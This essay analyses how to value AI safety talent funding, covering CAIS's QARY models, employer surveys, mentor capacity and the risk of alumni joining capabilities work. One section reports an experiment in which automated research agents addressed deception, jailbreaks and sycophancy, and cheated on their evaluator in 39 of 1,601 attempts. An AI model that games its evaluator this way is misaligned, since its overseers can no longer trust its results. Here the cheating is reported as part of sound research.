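Even a funder that knew how many careers each grant had changed would have to compare different kinds of grants, such as one for a university group that interests a few undergraduates and a stipend that keeps one scientist at work. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research nonprofit, published models that convert the value of both into *quality-adjusted research years*, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. That field studies how to stop specially designed inputs from causing a model to make mistakes. Work counts for more if its topic is more relevant to safety, and for less if it is done later.

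### From participants to QARYs

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four programmes and gives this formula for one participant:

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · q(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 60 years

Here s is a weight for the person's role and a is a weight for ability. The other terms vary over the 60 years: h is the share of full-time hours spent on research, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity compared with the person's peak, d the time discount, and q the chance that the person still works in AI. CAIS calculates the total for all participants with and without the programme, then divides the difference by the cost in millions of dollars.

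A research scientist has a role weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or doctoral student 0.1. A 5% chance of becoming a professor is therefore worth as much as a 50% chance of becoming a research scientist.

The simplest example is an invented programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and works from year 2 to year 60 on a topic with relevance 1. Without the programme, they would work on a topic with relevance 0. If nobody leaves and later work isn't discounted, each student is worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten together are worth 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million spent.

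CAIS then adds more realistic assumptions in stages. This table shows QARYs per $1 million after each stage for the Atlas Fellowship (a 10-day programme for high-school students), an undergraduate course called MLSS, a student group at a top university, and research stipends for undergraduates.

| Assumptions added | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
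| Chance of a research career, weighted by role | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance of topic | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

The stipends cost $50,000 in total. At 1.16 QARYs per student, the first stage gives 28 QARYs, which implies about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each. Estimates of the students' actual career prospects raise the total to 130. CAIS also expects the stipends to move students towards more relevant topics, which raises the total to 900. The last stage cuts it to 17 QARYs, or 340 per million dollars.

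That last cut is so large because most of an undergraduate's research lies in the future, and CAIS treats research a year from now as 20% less valuable than research today. By year 8, when a student now halfway through a degree might finish a doctorate, a year of work is worth 0.8⁸, or 0.17, of a year's work today. The 52 years from then until year 60 are together worth only 0.75 of a year's work today.

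### The results

CAIS applied the same method to three events for people who already do machine learning research: a prize challenge, and a workshop and a social at NeurIPS, a leading conference. It also calculated two baselines, in which a funder pays either one scientist for a year or one doctoral student for five years to work on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI model. These baselines are the closest thing in CAIS's models to an individual grant.

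| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| *Baseline: one doctoral student, five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Baseline: one scientist, one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
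| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

CAIS warns against reading the table literally, which would mean that a funder should hold parties. It intended the models only to support decisions, and most of the inputs are guesses that other people made after "a short moment of thought" and that CAIS later adjusted. Atlas's organisers were too busy to check the inputs for their programme. The model also excludes Atlas's aims other than technical safety research. It excludes policy work too, so the roughly 500 people in McAleese's non-technical total would produce no QARYs.

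### Which assumptions matter most?

The estimates depend most on how relevant each research topic is judged to be. Giving a student a 10% chance of moving from a worthless topic to one with a weight of 100 is worth as much as a 1% chance of moving to one with a weight of 1,000. Researchers disagree about such weights by orders of magnitude, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that two plausible views of relevance could produce results that differ by a factor of 1,000. By comparison, large changes to wages, fixed costs or job prospects changed the estimates by less than a factor of about three.

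The time discount has a different effect. It changes the results for all the student programmes by similar amounts, so their ranking mostly stays the same, except that the student group comes first at very high rates and ties for last at very low ones. But it hardly affects a scientist who works this year. The rate can therefore decide whether a funder should pay for students or for a researcher, as this rough calculation shows:

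| Value lost for each year of delay | Stipends, QARYs per $1M | One scientist, QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,800 | 180 |
| 20% (CAIS's figure) | 340 | 170 |
| 30% | about 70 | 160 |

The stipend column assumes all the research comes after a doctorate, from year 8 onwards. Counting some research during the doctorate might raise the last figure to about 110, still below 160. CAIS considers a rate of 30% plausible, so its range of views includes both answers.

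CAIS argues for a high discount rate because new research areas grow exponentially at first. It estimates that mechanistic interpretability might have 20% more researchers today if it had begun a year earlier. This argument is more about recruitment than the research itself, and Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule gives no similar reason to start early. Others think the best safety work needs more advanced models, in which case research could become more valuable over time.

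### How one year of work became 84

One reader couldn't see how paying a scientist for a year could produce more than 80 research years. The reply was that CAIS had rated this scientist's ability at 10, meaning ten times the average in machine learning, and the relevance of trojans research at 10. Multiplying the two makes one year count as 100 research years, which falls to 84 after discounting within the year and allowing for slightly less than peak productivity.

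The doctoral student has the same two weights but counts as a tenth of a scientist and is about half as productive as at the peak of a career. The rough calculation in the reply was 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 years × 0.5 = 12.5, where the final 0.5 is the discount. More exact numbers bring the result close to the published 8.7. CAIS defended the weight of a tenth on the grounds that few doctoral students become scientists and that scientists probably have more than ten times as many citations as doctoral students.

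The ability weight is harder to defend. Participants in the student programmes have average abilities between 0.9 and 1.5, so the baseline compares ordinary students with an exceptional scientist. The model assumes that a funder can reliably find such people. According to a footnote in the same post, however, it is doubtful that anyone could be confident, before seeing a publication record, that one person's ability is orders of magnitude above another's. If the scientist's ability were 1, they would produce 17 QARYs per $1 million, fewer than MLSS does.

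Another reader looked for the tenfold ability weight in the published code and found that every ability setting in the parameter files was 1. The weight must enter the calculation somewhere, because 84 is impossible without it, but someone who wants to test a different value needs to know where. A further reader asked which of the main inputs came from evidence the programmes had collected and which from CAIS's own views. Nobody appears to have answered either reader.

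Neither baseline describes the usual individual grant. At the LTFF's rate of about $100,000 a year, the same exceptional scientist would produce 840 QARYs per $1 million. A scientist of average ability would produce 84, and an average newcomer counted like an engineer or doctoral student would produce 8.4. An individual grant can therefore rank above the prize challenge or below MLSS, depending on how able the applicant is judged to be and whether they are counted as a scientist. All three figures cover only the funded year, whereas those for the student programmes include the rest of each participant's career.

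### Can a social event beat a salary?

The result for the NeurIPS social is the hardest to believe, and readers can reproduce it by multiplying four numbers. About 300 people came, and their average role weight was about 2.2 because many were professors. CAIS estimated that the event raised the relevance of their later research by about 0.05, and each career counts for about 4.3 years after discounting. The product is roughly 145 QARYs, close to the published 150.

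A rise of 0.05 is equivalent to 1 attendee in 200 leaving a worthless topic for one with a weight of 10 and staying with it, which means the party changed one or two careers. The model counts anyone who stayed more than five minutes. It includes the event's cost of about $15 per person but leaves out the cost of bringing everyone to the conference, because others had already paid for that.

One reader who went through the code was surprised that a social could produce half a QARY per attendee, and asked whether CAIS knew of an especially valuable collaboration that had started there. CAIS explained elsewhere that it had asked practitioners with direct experience of these programmes what participants worked on before and after. It agreed that this method was weak and said it would rather survey the participants. It also argued that the ranking of the events depends less on these estimates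 than on costs and on who attends, which differ far more between events. The reader who had prompted this explanation still had no idea where the practitioners' numbers came from.

The social would still be more cost-effective than the scientist if its estimated effect were a hundred times too high. It would fall to 170 QARYs per $1 million only if it changed about one career in 34,000, which with 300 guests is practically the same as changing none. The result therefore depends on whether the party changed anyone's research, which nobody measured. Even if it did, a funder with $1 million couldn't spend it on 190 such parties and expect the same return from each. CAIS made a similar point about scale and kept prizes and workshops in its plans.

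### The cost of one new researcher

A simpler measure is the cost of each person a programme adds to the field. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, estimate it at $12,000 to $30,000 for the camp. The camp paid their consultancy $10,000 for the assessment. They looked up 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety afterwards but not before, not counting publications from the camp project itself. Of these, 8 (7.9% of the 101) had no previous research experience in AI or a related field and so had plausibly changed direction.

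Their survey gave a wider range. Of 24 respondents, 4 (17%) called the camp pivotal, but if it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share is 4 of 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. At 100 participants a year, they calculated:

| | 10% become researchers | 5% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Camp costs $60,000 a year | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
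| Camp costs $300,000 a year | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

The headline range uses the two middle figures, but the true cost could be much higher. At a rate of 1.6% and a budget of $300,000, each researcher would cost about $190,000.

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with LTFF grants for learning new skills, which averaged $53,000 when scaled to a full year. The camp looks cheaper even if each of those grants added a researcher. If a $40,000 grant has only a 15% chance of adding a researcher, the more cautious figure in the worked comparison above, it costs $267,000 per researcher added.

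But the camp and the grants serve different purposes. One alumnus described leaving his job, spending four months on his camp project while learning the basics, going through two MATS programmes, and then working independently for about a year, with more than eight months of funding left. Counting only the camp's share of the cost makes such a researcher look very cheap. Ryan Kidd of MATS also objected to comparing the price of producing a new researcher with the price of supporting an existing one, since the field must produce researchers before it can support them.

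In the comments, Holton converted his estimate into QARYs. He assumed that each new researcher does 10 QARYs of work. At $30,000 per researcher, that comes to 333 QARYs per $1 million, which he said seemed similar to CAIS's figure for MLSS. But MLSS scores 19, and the figure that matches his is the 340 for undergraduate stipends. He may have read the wrong row, or used the 270 that MLSS scores earlier in the model, before the adjustments for ability, relevance and time.

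Joel Becker replied that the figure was far too high anyway, because engineers count for only a tenth of a scientist and, at a 20% discount, even an endless career adds up to five years. Holton then revised his estimate:

| Assumptions | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|
| $30,000 per researcher, 10 QARYs each | 333 |
| 20% discount, so that 10 years count as 4.5 | 150 |
| Half become scientists, and the rest count for nothing | 75 |
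| They start three years later | 38 |
| They work on topics with a weight of 10 | about 380 |

The last row is not Holton's. He and Becker both left relevance at 1, but CAIS gives trojans research a weight of 10. Some of the camp's alumni now do safety research at Redwood and Apollo that CAIS might well rate as highly. If the true cost is $60,000 per researcher, the fourth row falls to 19, exactly the MLSS figure. That assumption would undo all the corrections, so Holton's comparison could still be right.

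### What would an organisation give up for a hire?

Another way to value an added person is to ask employers. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how much money would have made up for going without a recent hire for three years. For a junior hire, the median answer was $250,000, and about a third of answers were above $500,000. For a senior hire, some answers were above $10 million.

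Readers noticed that organisations that valued staff so highly were not hiring many. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* (2018), 80,000 Hours acknowledged the tension and put hiring at around 30 to 50 people over the previous year. Its *Recap* of the debate lists several possible explanations. The estimates might be wrong, hires in the same role might differ greatly in productivity, the organisations might find money easy to raise, and keeping someone saves the cost of another hiring round. If money is easy to raise, a high figure reflects the employer's finances as much as the employee's value. 80,000 Hours advised people not to rely on the numbers when choosing a career, and a critic quoted in *Recap* asked why it didn't drop the question.

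Moss and Sleegers (2025), in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, separated three questions that older surveys had combined. Their 25 respondents led or advised effective altruism organisations, and not all worked on AI. The last column adds a calculation, based on the junior figure, of how likely a $40,000 grant must be to bring in such a person for the grant to be worth its cost.

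| What respondents valued | Junior | Senior | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring the first choice instead of the second | $88,737 | $455,278 | 45% |
| Filling the role instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 | 15% |
| A person of equal potential joining the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 | 2% |

Depending on which figure is used, the same people's answers could justify funding almost anyone or almost no one. The lowest figure applies if the grantee takes a job that another good candidate would have filled, and the highest if the grantee is a real addition to the field and stays for a whole career. The figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and individual answers typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. Respondents had only 30 minutes for the entire survey, and several found these questions too difficult.

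*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes a survey closer to AI safety. A blogger asked readers with experience of alignment or grantmaking to compare the value of various goods with that of one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, and kept 50 of the 61 responses. The median respondent considered the researcher as valuable as giving $125,000 to a good grantmaker. The blogger rounded this to $100,000, which someone familiar with MATS's costs said was four to five times the cost of adding one place to a cohort.

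The survey asked about a typical graduate, so it doesn't settle whether MATS should expand. An extra place would go to someone the programme would otherwise have turned down, and others would also have paid for much of that person's earlier training. The commenter replied that this would lower the value to three to four times the cost only if MATS could rank all applicants in a single order and admit them one by one. In practice mentors choose by different criteria and rarely compete for the same people, so the commenter stood by four to five times. The $125,000 itself remains a difficulty, because in the same answers a 5-point improvement in American AI policy was worth only $8.1 million, which one reader found extremely implausible.

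Employers can say what skills they need more reliably than they can estimate the monetary value of a hire. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports which skills 38 leaders in AI safety find hard to hire for and what training they recommend, but does not estimate the monetary value of a hire.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

The charity evaluator GiveWell publishes detailed estimates of how much good a donation does, mostly in global health. In September 2025, Trazzi asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone did the same for AI safety charities, for example by estimating how much $10 million would reduce the risk of extinction.

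Michael Dickens said that nobody could put the value of a talent programme into one number with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Rough estimates are possible, but the evaluator would have to make up uncertain inputs, readers would disagree about them, and different inputs would radically change the result. He still thought such estimates were underrated. After another reader corrected him, he acknowledged that Nuño Sempere had produced some in 2021.

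Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before joining Open Philanthropy, added that estimates go out of date quickly in AI safety. A line of research can fall out of fashion in a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of an organisation that works with one party. By comparison, one study that GiveWell relies on took eight years to complete. She also doubted that enough small and mid-sized donors would use the results.

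Her objection about speed applies less to talent programmes, which can already check whether their past applicants joined the field. It is far harder to estimate how much these applicants' research reduces the risk of catastrophe, and GiveWell's methods can't provide that estimate.

Some of the obstacles are social. Austin Chen of Manifund pointed out that AI safety is a small field in which opinions travel by word of mouth, and publishing criticism of people one knows takes a thick skin. Large grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, can show their analyses to their own donors and gain little by publishing them. Someone from Longview confirmed that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, but a donor with $5,000 can't see those estimates.

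Neel Nanda, a safety researcher and MATS mentor, suggested that evaluators take the more modest approach of estimating what another $1 million would do under each of several common sets of beliefs. Donors would then use the estimate for the set closest to their own. The discount table above works this way. Someone who thinks research loses 10% of its value each year should prefer the stipends, and someone who thinks it loses 30% should prefer the scientist, provided both accept CAIS's other inputs.

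This avoids pretending that everyone agrees, but it can't correct a bad input that all the scenarios share, such as a guess about a fellowship's effect on careers. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, by a first-year university student, offers a calculator that lets readers change the inputs. With assumptions the student considers very conservative, one more researcher is worth a few million dollars a year in donations. The median answer in the grantmaking survey was a single payment of $125,000 for an additional researcher. Readers can at least see which inputs to change to get from one figure to the other.

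Chen said in September 2025 that Manifund would probably publish some rudimentary estimates soon. When a reader asked about them in April 2026, he pointed to one analysis of AI safety YouTube channels, which he had written with Marcus Abramovitch. Manifund was not preparing any others.

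## Is a shortage of researchers still what holds the field back?

These estimates of an extra researcher's value hold only if somebody can put that person to work. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They described many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse, so an organisation may have money for another post and still leave it empty. When it hires, it looks for someone who can choose their own problems and contribute at once.

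This caution makes references unusually important. The interviewees most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague whose judgement they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, on the grounds that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Junior researchers therefore need a supervisor to train them and vouch for them. Someone who spends six months working alone on a personal grant may produce good research but have nobody who can tell an employer how they work.

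MATS calls its report "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". It chose which organisations to interview, spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work, and doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. It also has an interest in the answer, because it supplies mentors and references, and it asked for donations in the same post. But part of the finding is awkward for MATS, which trains many early-career researchers and gains little by telling donors that employers can't absorb the ones they have.

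More supervisors would not remove every obstacle the interviewees described. Some large organisations could have supervised more people but could not get approval for new posts. AI companies also tend to have their own engineers, who already know the systems, put safety research into their products, so a fellowship is a poor route into that work.

### Two thousand fellows a year

In her April 2026 review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. She writes that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, citing her own research, which she described as "coming soon". That research doesn't seem to have been published by early October, so readers can't yet check which programmes she means.

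Other figures are in a similar range. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* reports that Anthropic took 32 fellows from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, at most 1.6%, and gives a rough estimate of 3 to 10% for other full-time fellowships. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives 126 offers for 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, or 5.7%. These rates overstate how hard it is to get in somewhere, because people apply to several programmes. Someone who applies to five programmes that each accept 3% of applicants has about a 14% chance of at least one offer, if the decisions are independent.

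Even so, fellowships now train people much faster than the organisations on McAleese's list create jobs. At the growth rates he fitted, his total of 1,100 full-time posts would rise by about 300 in a year. If one post in ten also falls vacant, there would be roughly 400 openings for at least 2,000 fellows. The real gap is smaller, because his list leaves out most academics and part-time company staff, some fellows are still students, and others will take a second fellowship. But surveys of earlier cohorts suggest that about 80% of fellows stay in the field. If that held for this year's 2,000, the field would gain 1,600 people, more than McAleese counted in total. Either the placement rate will fall, or many fellows will work in places his list doesn't cover.

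A field can reject more than nine in ten applicants and still lack researchers if most applicants need help that nobody has time to give. Żurek observes that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, including at least a few of the 15 to 20 that prepare people for governance work. They apparently leave places empty rather than lower their already high standards. The *Roadmap* reports, based on anecdotes, that the median person accepted to a full-time fellowship has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or something equivalent. Even these fellows get a mentor when they arrive, and most of them probably need one.

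In summer 2026, 804 applicants reached the last stage of MATS's selection process. Of these, 519 reached a work test or an interview, and mentors put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126 of those 189 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. A mentor who expects one or two fellows has little reason to rank ten, so MATS probably turned away more than 63 good people for lack of room. But it could not have doubled the cohort from its lists, because they included only 63 people beyond the 126 who received offers.

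Some of the missing researchers may be among the applicants programmes reject, because selection is imprecise. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and finds that many send the same letter to someone who just missed a place and to someone with little chance. Almost all the letters advise people to apply again, and almost half recommend BlueDot, whose introductory courses someone who narrowly missed a place may well have finished. Capable applicants who get several such letters cannot tell that they came close, and some presumably give up.

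### How many newcomers can the field supervise?

The number of supervised places depends on how many supervisors there are and how many juniors each can take, not on how many stipends donors pay for. MATS had about 100 mentors and 120 fellows in its summer cohort, or about 1.2 fellows per mentor. If the mentors could take no more and donors had paid for 300 stipends, 180 of the recipients would have worked without a mentor.

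Most fellows need guidance for longer than a fellowship lasts. If S supervisors can each guide m newcomers at a time, and each newcomer needs a supervisor for d years, the field can take in S × m ÷ d newcomers a year. The table assumes, for illustration, that 150 people (a quarter of McAleese's technical total) can each supervise three newcomers, and that each newcomer needs two years of supervision.

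| Change | Newcomers a year |
|---|---|
| None | 225 |
| Donors pay for twice as many stipends | 225 |
| The field gains ten supervisors | 240 |
| Research managers let each supervisor take four juniors | 300 |
| Juniors need 18 months instead of two years | 300 |

Each additional supervisor can take on one and a half newcomers a year for as long as the supervisor stays. A grant that keeps a good researcher in the field until they can supervise others may therefore add more people than several grants to beginners nobody can train. Capacity also grows without funders' help, because some newcomers become supervisors. If one in ten of the 225 newcomers does, the field gains about 22 supervisors a year, or 15%, minus those who leave.

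Programmes are also trying to add places. MATS (2026) is moving to three cohorts a year, although a mentor who takes fellows all year round has less time for research. Research managers can raise m without being great researchers themselves, but Żurek reports that organisations find them particularly hard to hire.

None of this applies to people who can already work alone. John Wentworth had no supervisor in 2021, so his grant didn't take a supervised place from anyone else.

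### Managers, operations staff and grantmakers

Training programmes prepare people mainly for research. Chris Clay criticised this in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025), and added that employers tend to prefer former researchers even for jobs that involve no research. According to Żurek, organisations that need a head of operations usually want someone both experienced and committed to the field's aims, but mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". One such vacancy can delay several research hires. She also cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the openings at AI companies called for information security skills, which very few programmes teach.

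Grantmakers are even scarcer. Julian Hazell, who has moved from Coefficient Giving to the Astralis Foundation, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient's grantmakers routinely say their capacity limits how much they give, and that other major funders have said the same. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient describes a grant to two researchers who were leaving a large AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened with fewer grantmakers.

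Most of these sources want to recruit grantmakers, and Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder, but their hiring is consistent with what they say. Coefficient's technical safety team tripled in about a year, and Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10. Żurek guesses that growing faster might have lowered the quality of their work.

The shortage of grantmakers is especially bad for individuals seeking funding. Asya Bergal's team of 11 is a third of Coefficient's AI grantmaking staff, which implies a total of about 33 people. They have more than $1 billion to commit in 2026, or about $30 million each. At the LTFF's average grant of $38,000, each person would have to make nearly 800 grants, about three every working day. Even a grantmaker who likes funding individuals therefore has to spend most of the money on organisations.

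It isn't clear who should fill these jobs. 80,000 Hours wants candidates with professional experience, preferably in AI safety, while Jake Mendel of Coefficient has written that even junior grantmakers can help develop its strategy. A grantmaker who spoke to Żurek thought it usually isn't worth moving a senior person out of AI safety work and into grantmaking. Using the categories in the table above, such a move would give the field another grantmaker but might remove a supervisor.

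### Research that AI systems can already do

MATS's interviewees expected that within two to five years AI would reduce demand for juniors who carry out other people's ideas. At the end of 2025, technical organisations still mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Most expected that within two years they would put more value on people who create new approaches. They had already noticed that senior engineers get more out of AI tools because they recognise badly designed code, which juniors often accept and somebody has to rewrite later. When a reader asked, MATS had not formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up.

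A recent experiment gives better evidence about one kind of research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known problems with AI models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU, and got a score from a separate evaluator. The score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

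On all ten problems, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues rightly say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, and picking the best of that many would raise the score by chance alone. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result might well have fixed the method soon afterwards. The participants may also not have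 been the strongest in the field.

The costs are more striking than the scores. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. For $960 plus GPU time, five agents could try about 150 ideas in 48 hours. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200 and produced one untested idea.

The experiment did not measure how many researchers a team needs, and it offers no basis for cutting the field's headcount. Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks already measure, checked the benchmarks and set the rules. They also had to watch for cheating, which they confirmed in 39 of 1,601 attempts. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Teams that work this way would need fewer people to try out fixes for known problems, but they might need more to discover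 problems nobody has measured, because agents have no score to improve until someone builds a test. Chen and colleagues also warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research, where it is hard to tell good work from bad.

The result matters most to a funder when a newcomer proposes to spend six months testing a fix for sycophancy on a small model, because that proposal has lost much of its value as research. It may still be good practice, but the applicant should explain what they will learn that they could not learn by directing agents. Chen did this study as an Anthropic fellow, a mentored position for less experienced researchers, and it helped automate some of the work that people in such positions have done.

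In the capacity model, AI could raise or lower the number of newcomers. Supervising agents takes time that could go to juniors, and a supervisor who gets more from an hour spent on agents will take fewer juniors. But if agents answer a newcomer's routine questions and check their code, the newcomer may need a supervisor for less time. The interviewees' experience with code suggests that supervisors will take fewer juniors. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI shortens a researcher's training.

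Short timelines weaken the case for bringing newcomers into research more than into other work. The reader of Bergal's post who expected that half of newcomers would never catch up with AI systems agreed that this applied much less to policy and communications. The reader also thought newcomers would soon need some minimum of background knowledge even to manage AI agents usefully, because without it another agent could do the job. Anyone who shares this forecast should want newcomers to start now if they start at all.

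### Should funders still bring people in?

Bergal still thinks the field undervalues recruitment and training. She believes many of the people whom Apollo, Redwood, METR or Anthropic's safety teams would hire next could found or help lead a training organisation, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris agreed that anyone able to do this should seriously consider it, but said he did not know how many people could. Bergal's argument is consistent with MATS's interviews, which showed that the field has too few people to train its juniors, because she wants capable people to build training programmes. But those people might otherwise have become the supervisors that research organisations lack.

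The donations expected from AI company wealth give funders another reason to train people early. If billions of dollars arrive in 2027 or 2028, organisations will need staff who can't be trained at short notice. But people who begin retraining in late 2026 will have only a year or two of experience by then. They could fill junior posts if someone had time to supervise them, but few could run a team. Even Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo soon after his first grant, had prepared for years. The donations are therefore a stronger reason to fund experienced people who need a few months to learn the subject than to fund beginners.

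*AI safety undervalues founders* makes a different argument for recruiting widely. Most smart people work outside the field, so if it is short of ideas, it should try many people and expect most to fail. The essay favours contests and programmes that help people develop new research agendas. This is a sound reason to keep some first grants for unusual applicants, even when employers have more juniors than they can use. It is a weaker reason to pay for another person to work on an established agenda, where the main limit is a shortage of supervisors and AI agents are getting cheaper.

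### Three kinds of individual grant

The right grants depend on what the field lacks most:

| Main shortage | Grants that would help |
|---|---|
| People who have tried the work | More first grants, small and early |
| Supervisors | Fewer grants, for two years or more, to researchers who are nearly independent |
| Managers, operations staff and grantmakers | Grants to experienced people changing field |

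Most of the evidence favours the last two rows, but it comes from a small circle of people. Żurek had been around AI safety for four months when she published her review, and she warns that it relies heavily on MATS and on Coefficient's grantmakers. Her agreement with MATS about supervisors is therefore only partly independent evidence.

A funder could still make first grants to beginners but ask each applicant to name a supervisor and the hours that person has promised. Applicants on a mentor's waiting list would be good candidates, since at least one mentor already wants to work with them. If the mentor has no time, paying a research manager might help these applicants more than paying them stipends.

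Longer grants suit people who have finished a fellowship and done some good work but can't yet lead others. MATS's interviewees said three-month projects are often too short to show who can work independently. A two-year grant would give someone time to show they can, and perhaps to begin supervising a junior researcher.

Experienced people face different obstacles. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with professionals making serious efforts to enter the field and 7 with organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. Most of the professionals volunteered after an earlier article, so the interviews can't show how many others never try. Someone with a mortgage and twenty years in management may find a year at the LTFF's usual rate unattractive, especially with no job promised afterwards.

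One of Bergal's readers suggested insuring such people against failure. A funder would choose people it wanted to see start field-building projects and promise them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if their projects failed and they couldn't find another decent job. The most it could pay is $300,000 a person. But if a quarter of the projects failed and each person affected drew $5,000 a month for three months before finding work, the average cost would be $3,750 a person, less than a tenth of a $40,000 career grant.

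## Can making the field larger do harm?

Most of the calculations so far count a failed grant as wasted money. Asya Bergal, who wants funders to recruit more people, accepts that it can also do harm. In an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she writes that capacity-building can misrepresent the main ideas to a wide audience, put off people who would have been sympathetic, or empower people who make the field worse. She counts the conduct of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as one large harm. Her best guess is that groups working on global catastrophic risks have still done far more good than harm, but this is an overall impression, and she leaves most of the opposing arguments out of her post. Readers raised some of them in the comments.

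### People who end up at AI companies

Someone who learns machine learning to make AI safer also learns skills that companies need to make it more powerful. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one person recalls helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. This recruiter's clearest effect was on a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and has been there ever since.

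The recruiter calls this "paradoxical impact" but still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm. A few hours of conversation can redirect someone's career, but the recruiter barely knows them and has no control over what they do next.

Several sources give some idea of how often this happens:

| People covered | In capabilities or other non-safety work | In safety work at companies |
|---|---|---|
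| 72 MATS alumni, 2024 survey | 1.4% in capabilities | Not given |
| MATS alumni, Ryan Kidd's estimate in late 2025 | About 2% in capabilities at frontier labs | 22%, at for-profit companies |
| MATS alumni, career data quoted in 2026 | One in capabilities for every eight in safety | Not given |
| 647 people in Chris Clay's data | About 4.5% at frontier labs, outside safety teams | Not given |
| Past Anthropic fellows | Not given | Over 35%, at Anthropic |

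The 1.4% figure represents a single respondent. If 80% of MATS alumni work on safety, the eight-to-one ratio of safety to capabilities workers implies that about 10% work on capabilities, five times Kidd's estimate of 2%. The 10% may include people at start-ups and ordinary technology companies. A fair estimate seems to be between 2% and 10%. According to *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, most alumni who stay in AI safety work at nonprofits.

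One of Bergal's readers argued that even a much worse record could be acceptable. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people into each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which the reader thought much better. Someone from MATS guessed that one new safety researcher might offset 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps 10.

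This reasoning assumes that the danger depends on the ratio. If it depends more on how soon powerful systems arrive, the extra 500 capabilities researchers do harm whatever happens to the safety field. The reasoning also assumes that the safety work is useful. Another reader worried that techniques that make today's models behave well may speed up progress on capabilities without carrying over to much stronger models. On that view, some of the people counted as safety researchers should be counted as capabilities researchers.

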